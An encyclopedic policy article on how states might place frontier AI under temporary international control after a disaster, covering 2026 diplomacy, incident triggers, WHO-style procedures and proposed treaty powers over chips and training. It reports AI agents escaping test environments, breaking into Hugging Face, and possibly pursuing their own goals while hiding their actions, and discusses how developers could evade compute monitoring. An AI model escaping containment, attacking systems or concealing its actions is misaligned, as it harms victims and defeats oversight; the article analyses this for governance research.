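# Temporary International Control of Frontier AI After a Catastrophic Incident

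## What temporary international control would mean

Temporary international control of frontier AI is the idea that states might place the development of the most capable AI systems under an international authority for a limited time after a serious AI failure. No such authority existed in early December 2026. Most of the treaties and agencies that researchers and politicians have proposed for AI are preventive or would last indefinitely, so using them temporarily after a disaster would mean adapting them.

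Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work that produces them. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, defines it as the most advanced models currently available, which leaves out the training of new models. That omission would matter a great deal in an emergency, because a body with power only over finished models could do nothing about a more dangerous one still in training. Under either definition, a model at the frontier in 2026 will probably be ordinary a few years later, so a legal text needs a measurable substitute for the term, such as a limit on the amount of computation a developer may use in training.

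The event that would set control in motion is, provisionally, a catastrophic incident: one in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, mass harm or escapes human control. An interim authority is an international body that holds power over frontier AI for a limited time. Its mandate is the legal text that gives it its tasks, powers and duration, and a sunset clause is a provision that ends a power on a set date or event unless somebody renews it. (Such clauses differ a good deal, mainly in what follows if the members cannot agree on renewal.)

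International control is temporary if the powers expire, even if the organisation that holds them is permanent. A standing organisation could hold emergency powers over frontier AI for a year and then lose them, and it would count as an interim authority for that year. But a body that states set up for a year becomes effectively permanent if they renew it every year.

### Pauses, orders and agencies

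One advantage of a voluntary pause after an accident is that it needs no treaty and could begin the same day. But it does not bind competitors who decline to join, and each company decides for itself when it is safe to resume. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk, though none of them helped to fill in the details.

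Government encouragement does not necessarily change this. On 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed a White House AI accord and agreed dates with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors and committees would answer to the companies that appoint them, and no foreign government is involved.

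An emergency order by one government is different because the company has to obey it. In June 2026, after concern about a reported way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. The case shows that a national order can work quickly but can also affect people it was not aimed at. The order concerned access to finished models, and nothing in that account suggests that Anthropic had to stop developing new ones. It also left unclear what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed. Users abroad lost the models without their governments having any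 say, and the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), a statement by an industry group in Brussels, treated the directive as proof that Europe needed technological autonomy. An interim authority would have to answer the same questions about evidence and review, and many more governments would be entitled to ask them.

Finally, temporary control differs from a permanent international agency, which has no end date. The usual model for a permanent agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. AI already has a milder permanent organisation. On 16 July 2026 a group of states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with China as the depositary of the treaty. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian report,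 gives 29 initial signatories and a later total of 38. It describes an organisation for exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research, and mentions no power to inspect a developer or stop its work. WAICO therefore lacks the control that an interim authority would have for a limited time.

Proposals for an interim authority differ on what triggers control, who holds it, what the holder may do, and how control ends. The trigger covers both which events are serious enough and who certifies that one has happened. The holder could be a new body, an existing one, or a small group of states where the relevant companies are based. Its powers could range from requesting information to stopping a training run. The rules for ending control include what happens if members disagree about whether the danger has passed. These choices depend on each other.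 A government might accept a six-month power to stop its own companies but refuse a ten-year one, and presumably it would accept the shorter one only if it believed in the end date. If the trigger is open to argument, the choice of who decides matters more, since a rival could use a disputed incident to hold back the leading country.

### Consent and national law

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, can bind more widely, but it usually forms too slowly to govern the months after an accident. So if fifty countries agreed to suspend frontier training and the United States did not, the agreement would not oblige the United States to stop companies in California from training. Declarations and calls are weaker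 still, because they record only a political intention. A government that goes back on one may be embarrassed, but it does not break a treaty.

The main exception to the need for consent is the UN Security Council, which can order measures that bind all member states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Even so, states accepted this power when they joined the UN. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to frontier AI, can also each veto a resolution, so the Council could not impose controls on either country over its objection.

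Companies are not parties to treaties on arms or technology, so an international body normally reaches them through the state in which they operate. If an interim authority decided that all training above a certain size had to stop, each participating state would have a duty to carry out that decision. It would need a statute or licensing power that allowed it to order companies to stop, an office to issue the order, and inspectors and courts to enforce it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that had accepted the duty could not use gaps in its own law as an excuse, but a gap would still delay the order while training continued.

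Such gaps are likely. Biometric Update describes a layered system in which the UN provides a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments make and enforce the obligations, and independent evaluators check compliance. The national layer ranges from a voluntary federal process in the United States to binding duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they work, can slow or stop AI development. She is right under current law. An international authority would add a common decision about when to do so, and some assurance that the other side is doing the same.

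### The diplomatic record, September to December 2026

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, political leaders issued three public calls on AI safety, the UN Security Council met to discuss it, and the United States and China announced a dialogue. None of these steps creates an authority that can halt AI development. They came amid a series of incidents, the most important of which was in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

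Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first of the calls on 21 September. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to consider founding an international body that could write standards, make it possible to verify that states are keeping an agreement, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

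The phrase about convening states comes closest to emergency control but still falls some way short of it. The trigger would be a model's capabilities, so the institution could act before any harm occurred, but it would only convene a meeting. The signatories did not say what the meeting could decide. They also left the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from twenty states and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By the second half of November, the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

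Two days after the launch, on 23 September, the Security Council met at ministerial level under the French presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. That argument matters legally because the Council can act only on matters of international peace and security. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate the technology. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Neither position,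 as reported, supports a body that could order a halt.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (the administration's preferred word for frontier AI). He added that rapid progress was no reason to pause development, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he advised other countries to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for its own.

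China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position, at least in words. He wanted a global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and measures for responding to emergencies, and he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, adds the qualification that the system should rest on consensus. Such a system would presumably let China refuse any measure aimed at its own developers. Still, Fu's mention of emergency response is the closest that either of the two leading AI powers came to discussing post-incident control.

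The Council also heard from outside experts and company heads, whose requests were mostly about information. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei wanted systems for states to verify one another's commitments, and a notification system for incidents of global significance. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he saw the greatest risk in an imbalance of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and wanted open-source tools to spread control more widely. An interim authority would instead concentrate control, even if only temporarily.

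Later that week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to something much narrower, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and the Chinese government announced it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and a next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text refers to AI and an exchange "in November". On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the channel, which the two governments were still establishing, would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

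A warning channel matters for any later emergency regime because states can hardly respond together to an incident that one of them has kept secret. But even this modest step depends on national law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

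Companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November, after Emmanuel Macron had gathered governments, developers and researchers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised. They undertook to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish results that are not sensitive, strengthen early warning of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers also promised to set up ways to interrupt their systems, but no outside body gains the right to use them. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions.

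NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American Treasury secretary attended, but the United States was not on that list. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued, dpa-AFX reported, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could sell into a market. If governments adopted this requirement, national law would give the Call some force without American or Chinese consent. But the requirement would apply to sales, so a developer could keep training a model it did not yet sell.

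António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados with the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley. At its close on 23 November, he asked member states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The organisers had never intended to negotiate rules or found a new regime, as Goldberg explained beforehand in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation. Mottley wanted any government that buys an AI system to have the right to switch it off, as a condition of the purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte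 der Menschheit*. That would protect Barbados from a product in use there but would not affect development elsewhere. The same newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China.

The next scheduled UN meetings are for more discussion. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for a global dialogue on AI governance in May 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the UN's two AI bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review and perhaps strengthen those bodies only in 2027 or 2028, although any member state may bring a resolution to the General Assembly sooner. He thinks anything beyond frank discussion depends on persuading the US government to invest in the UN, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

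## Which incidents would justify it, and who would decide

States could base the trigger for an interim authority on a measurable threshold (such as a number of deaths), a finding by experts, or a vote by governments. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of all three because it alarmed governments without causing mass harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations escaped their restricted environments and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According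 to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

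The UN's scientific panel published its assessment on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The panel did not say that the incident met this definition, but it found that three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The word "reliably" is open to interpretation. OpenAI did stop the agents once it knew about them, but the panel thinks this doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

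The panel also offers two readings of what went wrong, with different implications for an international halt. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a failure the companies concerned could correct themselves. The more serious worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If the second reading is right, any developer using similar methods could have the same problem, and there would be a case for stopping more than one company. Bengio leaned towards the second reading, saying that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

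### Thresholds, findings and votes

A measurable threshold leaves the least room for argument after an incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. They were writing about prevention, but the same figures could serve as a trigger for international control. The Hugging Face break-in would not have met this threshold, since nobody has reported deaths from it or damage on that scale. Excluding such incidents is a serious weakness, because a near miss may be the only warning before a catastrophe.

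A damage threshold can also produce false alarms. WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017 and cost an estimated $8 billion. A researcher stopped its spread by the same evening, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House. If hackers had used an AI system to write WannaCry, the attack would have passed the threshold. But suspending the training of new models would have done nothing about software already in circulation, so a trigger needs to account for whether a halt would reduce the danger as well as how much harm has occurred.

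States could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, so that control could begin before any harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protections and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Banking has a compulsory version, in which regulators score the largest banks and a score above a set level automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. But bank regulators can demand the figures they need, whereas AI developers still run most of the tests on their own models. A developer could miss a dangerous capability through poor testing, or deliberately test too little to find it. A model might also cross the line in a test but be unable to do the same thing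 outside the test.

Expert judgement is more flexible. The UN's panel is the closest thing AI has to a group of experts who could trigger international control, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. They can take a near miss seriously and compare incidents across borders, which matters because, as the panel points out, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

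But the panel's assessment came nine weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, a delay that would be too long in an emergency. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation, so a developer that withheld its records could have left it with little to assess. Its remit excludes military AI, where a government would probably have the most reason to hide a failure. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it makes no recommendations, so somebody else would still have to decide whether its findings justified a halt.

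There is a good case for letting governments decide, since they can weigh the drawbacks of a halt and would have to enforce it. Governments on the UN Security Council already decide what counts as a threat to peace. But each government's vote would also affect its own position in AI. Governments whose companies were ahead would have reason to call an incident a local fault, while those whose companies were behind would have reason to call it a catastrophe.

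When the panel published its brief, the argument in the United States was already partly about motives. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accused AI companies of seeking regulation to escape liability for what they build. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government would not assume that liability. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, which reports both remarks, also relays an unconfirmed claim by the policy advocate Andrew Yang that the agents had left self-replicating code on public forums. Governments would need somebody to check that claim before they voted, because the incident would still be under way if it were true, and a vote that relied on it would be a false alarm if it were not. In September nobody had an international mandate to check it.

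All three triggers depend on early reporting. Zhang and colleagues compare the existing deadlines:

| Rule | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

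A deadline that runs from the developer's own discovery would have started on 20 July in OpenAI's case, four days after the victim went public.

A staged incident could set off any of these triggers. A state that wanted to hold back a rival could mount a cyberattack and leave evidence pointing to the rival's agents. A few weeks of doubt might be enough to start a halt, even if the evidence did not convince everybody. Attribution is slow even when nobody is trying to frame a third party. Governments formally blamed WannaCry on a group linked to North Korea only after the attack was over.

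The best protection against forged evidence and false alarms is probably to make the first consequence small. A report that an incident had crossed a threshold could oblige the developer to preserve its records and open them to inspectors. An expert finding could then trigger a short pause, perhaps of a month, that states had agreed to in advance. A longer pause could require a vote. A forger would have to deceive the inspectors to get a training run stopped, and a false alarm would halt work for weeks rather than years. These steps would be too slow if an AI system were still spreading while the inspectors read the records, so the authority would need a faster route for incidents still under way.

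### The World Health Organization's procedure

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs a procedure in which experts advise and an official decides. Its legal basis, the International Health Regulations, binds 196 countries. The latest version took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of them, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The full text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

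A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be an international emergency. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the state refuses WHO's help in assessing the event and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

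The Director-General, who heads WHO, then considers whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state, and if the two have not agreed within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

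Once there is an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on travellers or cargo. They expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency began. The Director-General can also end them early, and an affected state can propose this.

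During COVID-19 the committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. It met again a week later, and on 30 January the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. He declared it over on 5 May 2023. By then the Assembly had met several times, but WHO was still issuing temporary recommendations, apparently because it treated each renewed finding of an emergency as a fresh start. The three-month expiry forced regular reviews, but the emergency still lasted more than three years.

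The larger failure came after the declaration, though WHO can also be criticised for losing a week in January. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations are "non-binding advice". WHO had no means of enforcing them, and governments chose their own policies. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast Sweden's voluntary measures with China's "zero-COVID" restrictions and New Zealand's early attempt to eliminate the disease. They add that WHO was already weak when the pandemic began. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

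Several parts of this procedure would suit AI. The right to use unofficial reports would have mattered in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own part in it. The 48-hour limit stops an affected state from stalling. The 2024 amendments added a higher alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. An AI treaty could include a similar "high risk" clause to cover a near miss.

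But states probably accept an official who can overrule them on the facts because the official's decision leads only to advice. If the head of an AI authority could close data centres by declaring an emergency, the United States and China would almost certainly want a veto over the declaration. Evidence would also be harder to get. Laboratories can study a virus once it reaches their country, but outsiders can examine a model on a company's servers only if the company or its government lets them. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

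### The UN emergency platform

António Guterres proposed a more general trigger in 2021. His "Emergency Platform" would have brought together governments, UN agencies and others in a crisis that no single agency could handle. He developed the idea in a UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*, writing that the platform would not be a standing institution and that a large enough crisis would trigger it automatically. Elena Kosolapova, a policy adviser at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes it as a set of protocols that the UN could activate.

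Member states were then negotiating the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration on international cooperation. A critical blog post, *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, quotes wording that asked Guterres to draw up criteria for starting and ending a platform, which would last for "a finite period". That wording defined a complex global shock as an event that severely harms a significant proportion of countries and people, across several sectors. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far short of that definition.

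This wording does not appear in the corresponding commitment, Action 54(a) of *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024. Action 54(a) asks the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to such shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states, and does not mention a platform. By the end of June 2025, UN officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments later that year.

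Shortly before the Pact's adoption, the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) predicted that governments would leave unsettled what would trigger an emergency platform and who could activate it. If governments would not agree to an automatic trigger for a body that mainly coordinates, they are unlikely to agree in ordinary times to one for a body that could stop the world's most valuable companies from training models.

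### Does a crisis make agreement possible?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments might agree to far more after a disaster. Unlike most writers on AI governance, they designed their proposals for the aftermath of an incident, although they do not propose an interim authority with power over frontier development. Their argument has four steps:

1. Binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible at present. The United States and China put national advantage first, international institutions cannot enforce rules, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts.
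2. International rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks.
3. A highly visible shock raises the cost of inaction. It shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them, and makes coordination look necessary.
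4. The opportunity soon closes, and governments mostly use it to expand institutions and procedures that already exist.

They conclude that governments and companies should prepare now, so that they have something to adopt when a crisis comes.

The financial crisis is the paper's strongest case. Governments and central banks used emergency powers to support failing banks, while the G20 became the main forum for economic coordination. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, replaced a weaker predecessor. The paper attributes this response to four conditions that held at once: all the major economies suffered harm, institutions with the necessary capacity already existed, people understood how the failures had spread, and a few bodies had enough authority to act quickly.

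WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little followed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The paper credits the attack with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but notes that governments had begun drafting those norms by 2015, two years before the attack. COVID-19 was far larger than either of the other crises and, according to the paper, produced few or no lasting international arrangements. Its origins were disputed, expertise became political, and governments could blame one another.

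Only one of the three cases produced major international reform. This shows that a crisis can lead to agreement, but not that it is likely to. The financial case is also weak evidence about temporary control, since it was judged a success partly because its institutions are still in use almost 20 years later.

The Hugging Face incident came four months after the paper and met few of its conditions. The damage fell mainly on two companies, and no international body had the authority to act. The main facts became reasonably clear within weeks, but people still disagreed about what they meant. The paper therefore implies a weak response, and the calls and meetings of the following months fit that prediction. They are weaker evidence of what would follow an incident that killed thousands of people in both the United States and China.

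The most practical recommendation, from Wilkinson and colleagues, is for states to agree on a treaty's scope, main obligations and technical language before an emergency, and to divide it into modules that they can match to the crisis. The treaty should rely on existing enforcement mechanisms where possible. Crossing an agreed red line could activate a particular protocol, so that using AI to design biological weapons, for example, would trigger reporting. They also want each government to have emergency powers that begin automatically under defined conditions, subject to scrutiny and judicial limits.

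The proposal's precedent is an American draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and it sped up that agreement. But the proposal mentions no disaster that led to the agreement, so the example supports early drafting more than waiting for a crisis. The proposal would also leave the hard questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states decide to bring the treaty into force. A prepared text would save time on definitions, but after an AI disaster governments would still have to negotiate who may inspect whom.

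The third step is also open to a serious objection, because a crisis can just as easily produce blame, secrecy or a race. The paper partly accepts this, saying that crises do not reliably produce good governance and that uneven harm lets governments shift blame or claim a strategic advantage. An AI incident would probably do uneven harm, because it would begin with one company's model in one country. If the model were Chinese, many in Washington would see a reason to restrict China, and Beijing would have little reason to admit what had happened.

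A trigger could make the secrecy worse. If reporting an incident might lead to an international halt, developers and their governments would have a strong motive to classify it as less serious. The EU's code of practice tries to reduce this problem by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that protects a company only from blame, and a halt would harm it far more. A treaty could help by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, provided that inspectors had some chance of discovering it.

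The risk of a race is harder to remove. An incident that shows how dangerous a system is may also show how powerful it is, and a government that doubts its rival will stop has reason to speed up. Preparation reduces this risk only if it gives each side a way to check that the other has stopped, and a treaty text alone cannot do that.

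## The powers proposed for an international AI authority

Frontier models require computing power, algorithms and data. To halt development, an authority would have to restrict at least the first two, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. It would also need some power over models that companies had already released.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, proposed what is probably the most detailed set of such powers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction, and they intend the treaty to prevent its development, potentially for decades. They did not write it as a response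 to an incident, but an interim authority would need most of the same powers. Scher and colleagues also estimate how long some of these powers would take to put into practice.

### Finding chips and inspecting data centres

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised AI chips. If the authority did not know where these chips were, a developer could move its work to an undeclared site and ignore every other rule. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that states declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

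This limit fits the treaty's two compute thresholds, which count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training. Above 10²² FLOP, a training run would need approval and monitoring. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be illegal. On optimistic assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues make the same calculation for larger clusters, and estimate how soon after the treaty took effect governments could register them:

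| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Governments would take about as long to register most clusters as those clusters would take to finish a banned run. The largest data centres could pass the limit within hours, so an authority would need to have inspectors there on the first day or have the chips switched off. Sites of this size are the easiest to find, because they use as much electricity as a small city and show up on satellite images. Intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

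These estimates are hard to reconcile with the treaty's deadline, which gives states 120 days to declare and consolidate every covered cluster. If registering the smallest clusters took until the second year, an interim authority with a one-year mandate would expire before it had a complete register. Smuggling makes the task harder because official sales records would not show who has the smuggled chips now. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

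A register shows where chips are but not what they are used for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference). An authority without access to data centres could therefore only leave the chips running or shut them down, which would also stop every lawful service they provide. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than inference.

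Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but robust versions are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off. Under the draft treaty, operators must switch chips off whenever the authority cannot be sufficiently sure how they are being used. That rule would be valuable after an incident because the authority could act without first proving a violation.

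### Limiting training

Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because it is known before training, when nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much. The treaty also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, since a developer could otherwise keep improving a finished one.

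Other proposals set very different caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds for international agreements ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and an executive order by President Biden used 10²⁶. These two figures seem to be higher partly because crossing them led to extra duties rather than a ban.

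A fixed cap also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computation, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁴. Some proposals would have states review the threshold every year, while two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months.

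This is less of a problem for a short halt. At the average rate, six months of progress would reduce the necessary computation by a factor of only about 1.7. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it by a factor of about seven.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites, because both would make violations harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Each country would have an agency to tell researchers what is banned and to punish violations.

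They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on chips alone would eventually fail. If training kept getting cheaper at the present rate, dangerous work would move from data centres to ordinary computers, which a government might be unable to monitor and should not want to. This argument is strong for a ten-year halt but much weaker for a six-month one. An interim authority could reasonably leave most research alone at first, particularly because deciding what to prohibit would take time.

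### Withdrawing models already in use

Control after an incident would differ most from control before one in how it treats existing models. The MIRI draft lets people keep using them because Scher and colleagues judged the models of mid-2025 too weak for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run would also require controls on inference. After a serious incident, such a model might already exist, and a ban on new training would not affect it.

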